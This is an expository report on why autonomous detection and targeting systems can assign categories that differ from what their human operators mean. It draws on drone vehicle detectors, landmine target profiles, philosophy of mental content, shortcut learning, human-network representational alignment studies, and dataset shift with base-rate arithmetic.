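# When Machines and People Read Sensor and Intelligence Data Differently: Causes and Consequences in Autonomous Systems

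## How a sensor reading becomes a label and then an action

An autonomous system takes in data from sensors or other sources, sorts what it detects into categories, and acts on the result without a person approving each step. A self-driving car does this with cameras and radar, and some missiles and drones do it with heat sensors or video. Armed forces also use software that sorts photographs and phone records but leaves people to act on the results. Engineers fix the categories in advance, either by writing rules or by training a program on examples. The people who use the system have their own categories, often with the same names.

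A system's category or value can cover something different from what its operators mean by it. This difference is the *interpretation gap*, and it can exist even when the machine has no fault.

Suppose a drone circles over a road near a front line, and a computer marks every "military truck" in the video for an intelligence officer. Similar programs exist. Kostiv, Adamovskyi and colleagues (2025), two of whom are at Ukraine's defence ministry, worked on tracking vehicles in combat drone video in *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage*. They see such software as a copilot for an officer who would otherwise have to watch several video streams at once.

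### From pixels to an alert

A camera measures light and turns it into numbers. Software usually shrinks each frame before doing anything else. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested detection programs for military use at 640 by 640 pixels, or about 1.2 million numbers per colour frame. The software also skips frames. Kostiv and colleagues use around five a second, although the camera records thirty or more.

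The program uses those numbers to compute a set of rectangles, each around a patch of the image that may contain an object. Each rectangle is a *detection*, with a *label* for the category the program assigns to the patch and a *score*, usually between 0 and 1, for how strongly the patch fits that label. The YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of detectors, which dates from 2016, produces rectangles and scores in a single pass through one network, so it is fast enough for live video.

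The officer never sees most of these rectangles, because the program displays only those that score above a *threshold*. If the threshold is 0.6, the program shows a grey shape by the treeline labelled "military truck, 0.83" and drops another labelled "military truck, 0.41". Real software can be more elaborate. ByteTrack, a tracking method that Kostiv and colleagues review, first links high-scoring detections to the vehicles it is already following, then checks the weaker ones for any that continue a broken track. A detection that scores 0.41 can therefore be dropped or kept, depending on what was in the frame a moment earlier.

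What happens above the threshold depends on what people have connected to it. On the road, the system puts a mark on a screen, while an autonomous weapon carries out a strike. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that, once a person has activated them, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. The definition excludes software that only advises people. Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, doubt that this distinction protects much. They want states to halt AI target recommendations too until there are rules for them, and say that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation.

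Labels also enter a longer human process. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a legal analysis of the duty to verify targets, describes NATO's version. Staff nominate a candidate, research it, check that it is a lawful target, approve it, and then confirm before firing that the object in front of them is the one they approved. Sari expects autonomous weapons to take over only some of these steps, mostly near the end, where the task is to match an object against a description that people set beforehand.

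### Training on labelled examples

Nobody writes down a rule for what a truck looks like from 150 metres up. Engineers collect images instead, and annotators draw a rectangle around each object and choose its category from a fixed list. A program that assigns inputs to categories is a *classifier*, and the modern ones are neural networks: long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, the *weights*. Training sets the weights. In the simplest version the network takes an image *x* and gives a probability to every category on the list. If the annotators chose category *y*, the penalty for that image is −log p(*y* | *x*), which is about 0.1 when the network gave the annotators' choice 90 percent and about 2.3 when it gave it 10 percent. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly so as to lower the average penalty over all N examples,

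(1/N) Σ −log p(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*),

and repeats this many thousands of times. Detectors add a further penalty for badly placed rectangles.

Only images and labels enter that formula. An annotator may have had good reasons for calling something a military truck, such as knowing whose convoy it was in, but if those reasons aren't visible in the image, the network can at best learn something that correlates with them. The network also can't output a category that is missing from the list.

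The lists of categories differ a good deal. The Songdo traffic study, *Advanced computer vision for extracting georeferenced vehicle trajectories from drone imagery* (2024), has four categories, counts vans as "cars" and does not separate "trucks" by owner. *AutoDetect* (2025), on detecting tampered training data, uses a set of 1,456 images whose only categories are civilian car, military truck and military tank. None of these fits a grocer's lorry. A detector trained on that set alone would have to leave the lorry unmarked or put it under one of the three, and "military truck" looks like the nearest in shape. *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) uses a drone dataset with seven military categories, in which a truck can only be a "vehicle". Kostiv and colleagues use three classes, also all military. Their "Trucks" class includes fuel trucks, box-bodied army trucks and general-purpose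 military trucks, and the people who applied it came from a university and had worked with computer vision before.

Testing alone does not expose such differences. The usual practice is to hold back part of the labelled images (20 percent in the Songdo set) and count how often the trained network agrees with the annotators on them. But the same people labelled the held-back images from the same list, so the network can score perfectly even if the officer means something different by those labels.

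Liezenga and colleagues tested programs trained on civilian photographs on tanks, armoured carriers and cars filmed in France and Norway. Because of the civilian training data, they had to merge everything into one class, "vehicle", which for one training set also included sailboats and hot-air balloons. The best programs still reached only about 30 percent average precision, a measure that combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real objects found. Even a perfect score would not have shown that the programs could tell an army truck from a bus, because the test only measured whether they could find vehicles.

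### Target profiles and the landmine

This problem existed in weapons long before neural networks. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that presses for public scrutiny of weapons, described it in a 2019 discussion paper on what he calls *target profiles*. Any weapon that finds its own targets by sensor needs a target profile, which is the set of conditions under which it applies force, such as a radar signature moving at a certain speed or a heat source of a certain shape.

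His plainest case is the anti-personnel landmine, which international treaties define as a device designed to explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Nothing inside the mine corresponds to a person, though. A common type explodes when a weight of more than 10 kg presses on a plate mounted on a spring. The profile is "pressure above 10 kg" and the intended target is "a person".

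The things that press on a mine's plate with more than 10 kg overlap with its intended targets, but the two groups are not the same. An adult who steps on the plate is in both. A goat or a handcart can press hard enough without being an intended target, and a crawling baby counts as an intended target under the treaty wording but usually doesn't press hard enough. The soldier who lays the mine probably means something narrower than the treaty wording, namely an enemy soldier. A farmer walking home is a person and sets off the mine, but is not the soldier's intended target.

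Anti-vehicle mines work the same way but need more weight to trigger them. Moyes uses 150 kg as an illustration. In the podcast *Target profiles and labels*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) mention 30 to 50 kg or more for anti-vehicle mines and 5 or 10 kg for anti-personnel mines. A higher threshold makes *P* smaller, but the mine still responds only to weight, so a family car can set it off as well as a tank.

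How much the sets differ depends on the weapon. A profile built on the acoustic signature of one enemy ship may match almost nothing else. But as Moyes points out, such a narrow profile makes the weapon miss its intended target whenever the signal differs slightly from the pattern. Weapons with cruder profiles miss fewer intended targets but hit more of the wrong things. Moyes also expects problems to accumulate with use, and simple arithmetic supports him. If one passing object in a thousand matches the profile by mistake, and the objects are independent, the chance of at least one mistake after a thousand objects is about 63 percent.

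In another of his examples, a weapon homes in on the heat of vehicle engines, and the commander wants to hit armoured vehicles. Civilian cars are also in the profile. If the testers only tried the weapon on armoured vehicles, it would pass every trial, and they might tell the commander in good faith that it attacks armoured vehicles. To find out what else is in *P*, they have to test it on things outside *I*.

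A trained detector wired to a weapon has a target profile too. If *s*(*x*) is the score for "military truck" and *t* the threshold, the profile is every input with *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*, along with any other conditions the designers attach. Raising *t* can only shrink this set. That excludes civilian lorries if they score lower than army ones, but it doesn't help with a civilian lorry of the same make as the army's. The larger difference from the mine is that nobody can read the profile off the device, whereas "above 10 kg" fits on a label. Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that even the developers of large trained networks cannot follow how an input leads to an output, so a user may not know which mistakes to guard against.

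### Category, value and instruction

The officer and the system can differ on the category (what counts as a military truck on the road), the value (how much a truck matters) and the instruction (what should follow once one appears).

The category "military truck" might mean a truck built for an army or a truck that an army is using. A camera can help identify the first kind, but whether an army is using a truck can change within the hour. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that soldiers requisition to reach the front, which is a lawful target only while they use it for that. It also warns that a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. It proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, whose appearance usually indicates their purpose.

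Even if every label is right, the scores don't show which detections matter most, because they measure only how well each object fits its label. If a fuel truck scores 0.71 and an empty lorry 0.93, a screen that lists detections by score puts the empty lorry first, although the officer would rather hear about the fuel truck. In NATO's process, as Sari describes it, analysts rank targets by what they contribute to the enemy's operations, and staff later rank them again against the commander's objectives. The image contains little of the information needed for these rankings, and a single "Trucks" class doesn't distinguish the two vehicles.

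An instruction can fail even when the system gets both the category and the value of a target right. Suppose the commander wants to follow the trucks for a week to find the depot they come from. A system with the rule "military truck above 0.6, therefore strike" destroys the first truck, and the depot stays hidden. Wood and Rebera make a similar moral argument that a system may correctly identify people as enemy combatants who can lawfully be attacked and still miss what bears on whether to attack them. Part of the difficulty is that the operator gives the instruction for a type of target, and the machine applies it to individual targets, including ones the operator did not have in mind.

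In practice, the sensor reading, the label and the action are hard to separate. An officer who says "military truck" may mean "truck worth stopping", which adds a value judgment to the label. If something goes wrong, it isn't always clear afterwards whether the mistake was in the classification or the value judgment.

### Faults that look similar

Wrong labels also have other causes, and asking what would fix them helps tell them apart. In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Holland Michel (2021) requires an autonomous system's data to be complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data from its development and testing. A cracked lens or a jammed receiver can make data fail the first three conditions. Replacing the lens fixes that error, but a system can still label a civilian lorry filmed in perfect light as a military truck. Data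 can fail the fourth condition even when every part works, because a change in the surroundings can open an interpretation gap.

Random noise varies from frame to frame. Video compression, for example, might make the score of one parked truck vary between 0.57 and 0.64, turning the alert on and off as the score crosses the threshold. Averaging over a few dozen frames steadies the score, but it doesn't correct an error that persists across frames, as with the civilian lorry.

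A record can be correct when written and later become outdated, even if people and software mean exactly the same thing by its label. For example, a database may still list an army depot that the army has since left. Such a record needs to be checked again.

Disagreement among people is harder to separate from the gap between people and the machine. According to the ICRC, some states, including Belgium and France, take a white flag to mean surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate, so no machine category could match both. Two officers on the same road may also differ over whether a pickup with a machine gun on the back is a truck, and the gap between the system's category and the officer's then depends on which officer is meant. Annotators disagree in the same way, and whatever they settle on becomes the label. Kostiv and colleagues had several team members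 review each vehicle's track to reduce errors. This makes the labels more consistent, but whether they are closer to what the officer means depends on who the reviewers were.

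## What a learned category refers to

When training ends, a detector's weights determine its answer for every image a camera could ever send it, but annotators supplied answers for only a few thousand of those images. A category's *extension* is everything the category applies to. The extension of the officer's "military truck" includes trucks that nobody has photographed and some that nobody has built yet. The extension of the detector's label is every input that the weights place under it. Whether the two match depends on how much a limited number of examples can settle about a category, which philosophers were already debating in the 1950s for reasons unrelated to machines.

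### Why the examples leave the category open

The argument has three premises:

1. Training fixes a system's answers on a finite number of examples.
2. Many different categories give the same answers on those examples.
3. The examples provide no reason to prefer one category to another that gives the same answers on them.

It follows that the examples alone do not settle which category the system has learned.

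A 640 by 640 pixel colour frame can take 256^1,228,800 different forms, a number with almost three million digits. Nearly all of them look like random noise, but those that look like a vehicle on a road still vastly outnumber the images in any dataset.

A toy case illustrates the second premise. Suppose the software records only whether a vehicle is green, has six wheels, and is on a dirt track, which gives eight kinds of vehicle. Suppose also that the officer means a green vehicle with six wheels, wherever it is. The training images show only two kinds: green six-wheelers on a dirt track, which the annotators labelled "military truck", and vehicles with none of the three features, which they labelled "other". A rule can assign either label to each of the other six kinds, so 2⁶ = 64 rules agree with every training label. "Green with six wheels" is one of them, but so are "green", "on a dirt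 track", and many rules that have no short description.

All 64 rules receive the same penalty in training, and testing them on held-back images doesn't distinguish them either, because those images show the same two kinds of vehicle.

The network's design, the training procedure and the random starting weights all help determine which rule a network learns. They also help it classify new images correctly. Real held-back images are never exact copies of the training images, and most categories that fit a real training set would fail on them, yet trained networks often do well. So the argument doesn't show that a network might have learned just any category. It leaves open which one the network learned among those that it can easily compute and that also fit the held-back images.

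Nelson Goodman's example of "grue", from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), makes it difficult to settle that choice by simplicity. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future date *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which disagree about every emerald that nobody examines before *t*.

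Which category looks simple depends on the vocabulary one starts from. Grue can seem contrived because its definition mentions a date. Goodman responded by adding "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to mention the date to define "green". Goodman thought that people rightly prefer "green" because they have a long record of making predictions with it.

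A network has no such record. Which categories are simple for it depends on what its design makes easy to compute, such as patches of colour and texture. If every drone flight in the training data took place in the morning, "truck with its shadow to the west" fits the labels as well as "truck" does. The officer would find that category absurd, but the network may compute it more easily than any category that involves armies.

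### The frog and the disjunction problem

Frogs catch flies by snapping at small dark things that move, so they also snap at a dark pellet that an experimenter moves past them. Some cells in the frog's eye respond to both flies and pellets. The frog makes a mistake with the pellet if the cells' activity means "fly", but not if it means "small dark moving thing". *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* raises a similar question about neurons that hunting insects use to track targets, whose activity might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot.

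Jerry Fodor gave the difficulty its best-known form in 1984, as the *disjunction problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives an example in which dogs cause a certain mental symbol, and a fox in bad light occasionally does too. The natural reading is that the symbol means "dog" and the fox is a mistake, but the symbol could equally mean "dog or fox" and apply correctly to both. Similarly, if a detector labels a green civilian lorry a military truck, someone could defend it by claiming that its category was always "military truck or green lorry". Calling the output an error requires an independent reason to read the category as "military truck" alone.

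Philosophers have looked for that reason in a symbol's causal history, in its function, and in the way people use it.

On the causal view, a symbol means whatever causes it in the right way, perhaps under normal conditions such as good light. Fodor raised an objection that applies closely to machines. Suppose a learner trains on dogs, then sees a fox after training ends and produces the "dog" symbol. It would have done the same if the fox had appeared just before training ended, so it may just as well have learned "fox or dog". One can answer that the teacher meant "dog", but then the meaning comes from the teacher's intentions, and causal theories were supposed to explain meaning without relying on intentions.

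Fodor's own proposal was that foxes cause the symbol only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but dogs could go on causing it without foxes. The proposal has trouble with things the system can't tell apart. The encyclopedia's example is jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people called jade when nobody could distinguish them. Whatever stops one from causing the symbol also stops the other, but Fodor's test requires the dependence to run one way only. The same is true of army trucks and green lorries for a detector that responds to green paint, so Fodor's test doesn't pick out either as what the detector's category refers to.

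Accounts based on function start from what a thing is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, their advocates usually take this to be what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. Ruth Millikan applied this idea to the organs that use a signal. The frog's signal helped its ancestors only when there was food in front of them, so on her account it means something like "frog food", and responding to the pellet is a mistake. Fred Dretske held that individual learning can also give a signal its function. Fodor replied that selection depends only on how many flies a frog swallows, and in a pond where nearly all the small dark moving things are flies, that number is the same whether the frog is after flies or dark dots. PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content* lists this kind of indeterminacy as the main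 objection. In a comment on The Brains Blog's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan claimed more broadly that none of the available naturalistic accounts is enough to pick out the fine-grained content that people assume mental representations have.

The closest thing to natural selection for a trained detector is training, which kept weights whose outputs matched the annotators' labels. But all 64 rules in the toy case match those labels, so training does not single out one of them. If we say instead that the detector's function is to find military trucks, that function comes from the people who built it.

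The remaining answer is that users give the symbol its meaning. A column of mercury in a glass tube responds to both temperature and air pressure, and people can use it as a thermometer or as a pressure gauge. Philosophers call this *derived* meaning, the kind a stop sign has. Derived meaning cannot explain how thoughts get their meaning, because it presupposes people who already mean things. That is not a problem for a label on a screen, because people chose the words "military truck" for their own purposes. The officer's use of those words sets the standard by which applying them to the green lorry is an error, so this answer suits the interpretation gap best.

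Naming a learned category "military truck" doesn't change what triggers it, just as calling a mercury column a thermometer doesn't stop it from responding to air pressure. If users mean different things by the label, someone has to decide whose meaning counts when testers look for errors.

### Shortcuts, and networks that differ only by chance

Networks learn unintended categories in practice. *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) collects examples. A *shortcut feature* is a property that predicts the right label in training without being what the label means. In one demonstration, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right, so every training picture of a star fitted both "star" and "something at the top right or bottom left".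 The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes, it classified them by position. In another example, a pneumonia detector relied on a metal token on chest X-rays. The token revealed which hospital had taken the image, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

In these cases a person can spot the shortcut afterwards. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that training can leave open what a model learns even when nobody has planted an alternative. They call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data. They trained fifty copies of an image classifier with the same design and data, changing only the random numbers. The copies were almost equally accurate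 on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on images that the researchers had pixelated or altered in contrast.

The experiment isolates one of the influences on which rule a classifier learns. Every copy had the same data, so the data can't explain why one copy handled pixelated images better than another. Two truck detectors with the same test score, or even two training runs of the same product, may therefore respond differently to an unusual truck, and a buyer couldn't tell this from the score. The classifiers in the experiment are old, but even a far more accurate newer network can learn any of several categories that fit all its data.

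### How people and networks group things

Another way to find out what a network has learned is to test which things it treats as similar. Cognitive scientists test this in people by showing them three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. Researchers can run the same test on a network by comparing its internal representations of the pictures, which are the lists of numbers it computes for each one. The two pictures with the closest representations count as the similar pair, and the third is the odd one out.

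Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, collected human answers for this purpose. According to their 2024 preprint of the same title, 473 people judged three kinds of triplet. Some triplets mixed broadly different things, some required fine distinctions within one category, and some tested where one category ends and the next begins. To measure how far people agree, they compared each person's answer with the majority answer of everyone else who saw the same triplet. They then scored several networks against the majority answer, which guessing would match a third of the time.

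| Kind of triplet | Networks matching the majority | People matching the majority of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46–58%, one network 63% | 66% |
| Boundaries between categories | 82–94% for classifiers and networks trained to match images with text, 70% for a captioning network | 89% |

The networks did best at the boundaries between categories, which ordinary classifier training emphasizes most. When the things being compared were broadly different, a standard classifier was barely better than guessing. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, a blog post by two of the team (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), gives an example. Shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most of the networks pick the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture. Muttenthaler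 and colleagues found that one network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits for similar reasons.

A vehicle detector could therefore separate trucks from tanks as well as people do and still represent the similarities between vehicles oddly. This would matter when something outside the training categories appears, such as a combine harvester. The network would place the harvester near whatever has similar learned features, which may not be what an officer would compare it to.

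People and the networks were also often unsure about different cases. The researchers took slower answers as a sign of doubt in people. The networks' uncertainty had little or no correlation with answer time on the broadly different things (−0.01 to 0.18) and a higher correlation at category boundaries (0.21 to 0.43).

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) studied which properties drive such judgements. They took 4.7 million human odd-one-out answers about 1,854 objects and had an image classifier, VGG-16, do the same task. From each set of answers they computed dimensions that could predict the choices, 68 for people and 70 for the network. Two experts then judged whether each dimension was mainly about meaning, such as "related to food", or mainly about appearance, such as "round" or "green".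 The human dimensions were mostly about meaning, while the network's were more often about appearance or a mixture of both, such as "green and organic". VGG-16 is more than ten years old, but the experts found the same tendency in four other networks.

In the truck example, a network that leans towards appearance will apply the label "military truck" correctly wherever army use and an army look go together, as they do in most training images of army trucks.

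### Why a test that works for people can fail for a model

People also learn categories from a few examples. When a recruit who has seen a few trucks passes a short test, the instructor is usually right to believe that the recruit has understood the category. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why such tests work for people and why they may fail for language models, the programs behind chatbots.

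A concept can be used to judge a set of items, such as all the poems that might or might not be haiku. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function *f* that gives 1 to each item it counts as falling under the concept and 0 to each item it doesn't. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. People hold only some of the possible interpretations, which form a set *F*ₕ. This set is small because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question can expose the error.

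A good exam consists of a *keystone* set, a minimal group of questions that only someone with the correct interpretation, *f*\*, can get entirely right. If *f* is in *F*ₕ and agrees with *f*\* on every keystone question, then *f* = *f*\*. But a model whose interpretation lies outside *F*ₕ can agree with *f*\* on every keystone question and differ elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a *potemkin*, after the fake villages.

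In the toy truck example, suppose recruits who misunderstand "green with six wheels" always take it to mean either "green" or "six wheels". An instructor can catch both mistakes with two questions, one about a green four-wheeler on tarmac and one about a white six-wheeler on tarmac. A recruit who says no to both must have the right rule. If a network says no to both, its answers rule out only 48 of the 64 rules that fitted its training data, and fifteen of the remaining sixteen are wrong. The instructor can conclude more from the recruit's answers because the instructor already knew the only two ways recruits misunderstand the phrase.

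To find out whether language models really have potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven of them on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. They used the definition of each concept as its keystone, since a person who can define a haiku properly can usually recognise one. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time. The researchers then gave them three tasks that required using the concept, and counted only the cases where the definition had been right:

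- When the models had to decide whether an example fitted the concept, the failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1, so about 27 percent of the answers were wrong.
- When they had to produce an example themselves, they failed 40 percent of the time.
- They also failed 40 percent of the time when they had to edit an example so that it fitted the concept or stopped fitting it.

In one case GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then wrote lines that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly said they didn't. So the model may have no single wrong interpretation that better questions could uncover. To check this, the researchers had models produce examples and later classify them. The models contradicted themselves at rates from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, again on a scale where 1 is guessing.

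One definition may be a weak test of understanding, so the researchers also ran simulations in which a model had to classify several examples correctly before it counted as having passed. Its later answers were only modestly better. It is harder to judge how people would have done, because the researchers give no human scores on the same tasks, only examples of errors that no competent person would make. Some wrong answers may also have been slips, which people who understand a concept make too.

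They also tried an automatic method, in which a model writes new questions on a concept, answers them and then grades its own answers. The answers and grades disagreed in about 31 percent of cases, or 0.62 on the same scale. The researchers call this a lower bound on potemkins, because a model that makes the same mistake when answering and grading will not mark the answer wrong. But grading errors also count towards the figure. And o3-mini, which hardly ever contradicted itself in the earlier check, scored 0.66 here, so the two measures must partly capture different things.

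The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about models in use in late 2026, which may do much better. But the reasoning about exams doesn't depend on the rates. A high score on questions written for people is evidence of understanding only to the extent that the model makes the kinds of mistakes people make, and that needs a separate check. The same applies to a detector that passes a trial with ten well-chosen vehicles.

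### When the people's categories are incomplete

So far, this report has treated the officer's category as correct and the system's as the one that may deviate from it. But a system may also pick up something real that its users have no word for.

*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this and proposes a way to detect it. In its example, someone who believes the Earth is flat navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole, and expects one to grow as the other shrinks. A traveller who dives deep into the ocean gets closer to both poles at once, which this person cannot explain without a third concept, depth. A network that predicts positions accurately might use depth internally, and its reasoning would then look contradictory in terms of the two known concepts.

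The measure compares directions in the network's internal representation. Each named concept has a direction, and a separate tool, a *sparse autoencoder*, extracts further directions that nobody has named. Let *Z* be the similarity between two named concepts, and *S*₁ and *S*₂ their similarities to an unnamed one. The three are *frustrated* if

sign(*Z*) ≠ sign(*S*₁ · *S*₂).

The two distances oppose each other, so *Z* is negative. Both shrink with depth, so *S*₁ and *S*₂ are also negative and their product is positive. The signs conflict, which suggests that a concept is missing from the list.

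Parisini and colleagues simulated positions on a round Earth and on a flat one, 50 times each. They gave more weight to directions that change the network's prediction, especially in borderline cases. With this weighting, the measure was significantly higher for the round Earth (p = 0.0054). With ordinary geometric similarity, the difference was not significant (p = 0.118). They had built the contradiction into the simulation, so the result shows that the measure can detect one under favourable conditions. They also report that they found frustration in real language and vision tasks, and that adding the missing concept made the relations between the known concepts more consistent.

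A requisitioned van on the drone's road is both "civilian make" and "in military use", though an analyst might expect these categories to exclude each other. If a network has learned a visual sign of requisitioning, such as mud smeared over a company logo, that feature will raise both scores, and the analyst may mistake this for a malfunction. The best remedy would be to change the analyst's categories rather than the network.

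### Whether larger models will converge on human categories

Some researchers expect much of the problem to disappear on its own. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their internal representations become more alike, because they all model the same world. People live in that world too, so the networks might end up with categories close to human ones. The toy argument doesn't rule this out, because a large model's varied training data covers far more than two of the eight kinds of vehicle, and each additional kind halves the number of rules that still fit.

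The evidence on how closely networks match human judgements is mixed. *Human alignment of neural network representations* found that a network's size and design had essentially no effect on how well it matched people's odd-one-out choices, while training data and objective mattered more. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that networks of various designs and sizes could match human judgements of shapes well. The best match was always in the final layer of convolutional networks, but in the middle of another type of network, trained on pairs of images and text. A network that represents shapes much as people do in its middle layers may therefore still label them differently.

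Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two large models that take both images and text, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did about as well as the better image networks, or slightly better. Image networks with different training objectives had quite dissimilar representations. They became much more alike only after the researchers trained them further to imitate human judgements, which also raised their agreement with people. Larger models have appeared since, so these results can't settle what effect scale will have.

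Another problem with measuring human likeness is that researchers often adjust a network's representation to fit human answers before they score it. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether this procedure can identify the right model. They fitted twenty networks to human odd-one-out data, used one of them to generate artificial answers, and then fitted all twenty again to see which predicted those answers best. The network that had generated the answers predicted them best less than 80 percent of the time, even with millions of triplets. Guessing would be right 5 percent of the time, so the procedure is useful, but a good fit to human behaviour does not show that a network represents things as people do. This is the underdetermination argument again, applied to the network instead of the category.

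Suppose nevertheless that convergence were complete, and a detector grouped things exactly as a typical person does. On the triplets of broadly different things, the weakest network in the table was about 26 points below the level of agreement among people, and the best was less than five points below. Complete convergence would close those gaps and remove errors like the starfish, along with probably most shortcuts that rely on texture or background. But people would still disagree with each other, since they matched the majority only 62 percent of the time on those triplets. An officer's idea of a military truck may also be quite different from a typical person's, because it comes from military training.

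Even a detector that matched human vision perfectly would label a requisitioned van as civilian, because the picture doesn't show who is driving it. An officer counts the van as military because of a report about the driver.

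## When the world differs from the training data

Suppose the detector on the officer's drone was trained on pictures of one road in one summer, and labels every vehicle there as the officer would. It will still be used in other months and on other roads. A difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use is called a *distributional shift*, or dataset shift. Some shifts make the detector mislabel vehicles, while others change how often its alerts are right without affecting how well it tells one kind of vehicle from another.

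### Inputs, base rates and links

Let *x* be an image and *y* its correct category. The joint probability P(*x*, *y*) gives how often each combination of image and category occurs, and it splits into two factors in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*y* | *x*) P(*x*) = P(*x* | *y*) P(*y*).

P(*x*) is how common each image is, and P(*y*) is the *base rate*, or how common each category is. P(*y* | *x*) is the chance that a vehicle with a given appearance belongs to a given category, and P(*x* | *y*) covers the appearances that a category produces. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, sort shifts by which factor changes and which stays the same. On the drone's road, they look like this:

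- *Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs. Snow falls, or the drone gets a new camera that looks straight down. P(*x*) changes, but P(*y* | *x*) does not, since an army truck under snow is still an army truck.
- *Prior probability shift* is a change in the base rate. The front moves away, and military vehicles drop from half the traffic to one vehicle in a hundred. P(*y*) changes, but army trucks look the same as before, so P(*x* | *y*) does not.
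- *Concept shift* is a change in the link between appearance and category. The army sells its older trucks to farmers, who drive them on the same road without repainting them. The camera records the same images, so P(*x*) stays the same, but fewer of the green trucks now belong to the army, so P(*y* | *x*) changes.

Snow is harder to classify than the list suggests. Moreno-Torres and colleagues separate problems in which the inputs determine the category, such as detecting card fraud from a customer's behaviour, from problems in which the category produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. They define covariate shift only for the first kind. Vehicle detection is the second kind, because a truck produces its image. By their definitions, snow causes a concept shift because it changes the images that army trucks produce. Later authors often use "covariate shift" more loosely. Li, Lu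 and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, apply it to any change that preserves the correct label, including image noise and the step from photographs to cartoons. The looser usage fits the officer's point of view, since the officer would give the truck the same name in any weather.

Images that never occurred in training pose a further difficulty, because P(*y* | *x*) has no value there to compare with the new one. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the existing definitions of a changed link fail when the two sets of data do not cover the same inputs. The detector still gives an answer for a snowy road, using whichever rule the network happened to learn among the many that fit the summer images.

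Moreno-Torres and colleagues also mention shifts in which both factors change together. They write that researchers mostly leave these shifts out because they are rarer and so hard that the team considered them impossible to solve. A retreat during the first snowfall would be an example.

### What an alert is worth at different base rates

A base-rate shift can do a lot of damage without the detector getting any worse. Suppose the detector labels 95 percent of military trucks correctly and puts the same label on 5 percent of other vehicles by mistake. Suppose too that every military vehicle on the road is a truck. If *b* is the share of vehicles that are military, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a vehicle labelled "military truck" is one:

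0.95*b* / (0.95*b* + 0.05(1 − *b*)).

With 10,000 passing vehicles, the average results are:

| Military share of traffic | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% |

The officer sees the same labeled rectangle in every row. When half the traffic is military, an alert is nearly enough evidence that a vehicle is military. When 1 percent is military, five out of six alerts are for civilian vehicles, because 9,900 civilian vehicles could trigger a false alarm and there are only 100 military trucks to find.

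Overall accuracy, the figure usually reported for a test, does not show this. The detector classifies 95 percent of vehicles correctly in every row of the table, so a supplier could truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy. For 95 percent of alerts to be correct on the road with 1 percent military traffic, the engineers would have to cut false alarms from one in 20 civilian vehicles to about one in 2,000 without missing more trucks.

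When the system gives no alert, on the other hand, the vehicle is less likely to be a military truck as military traffic gets rarer. On the busy military road, 5 percent of the vehicles without an alert are military trucks, compared with only about 0.05 percent on the quiet one.

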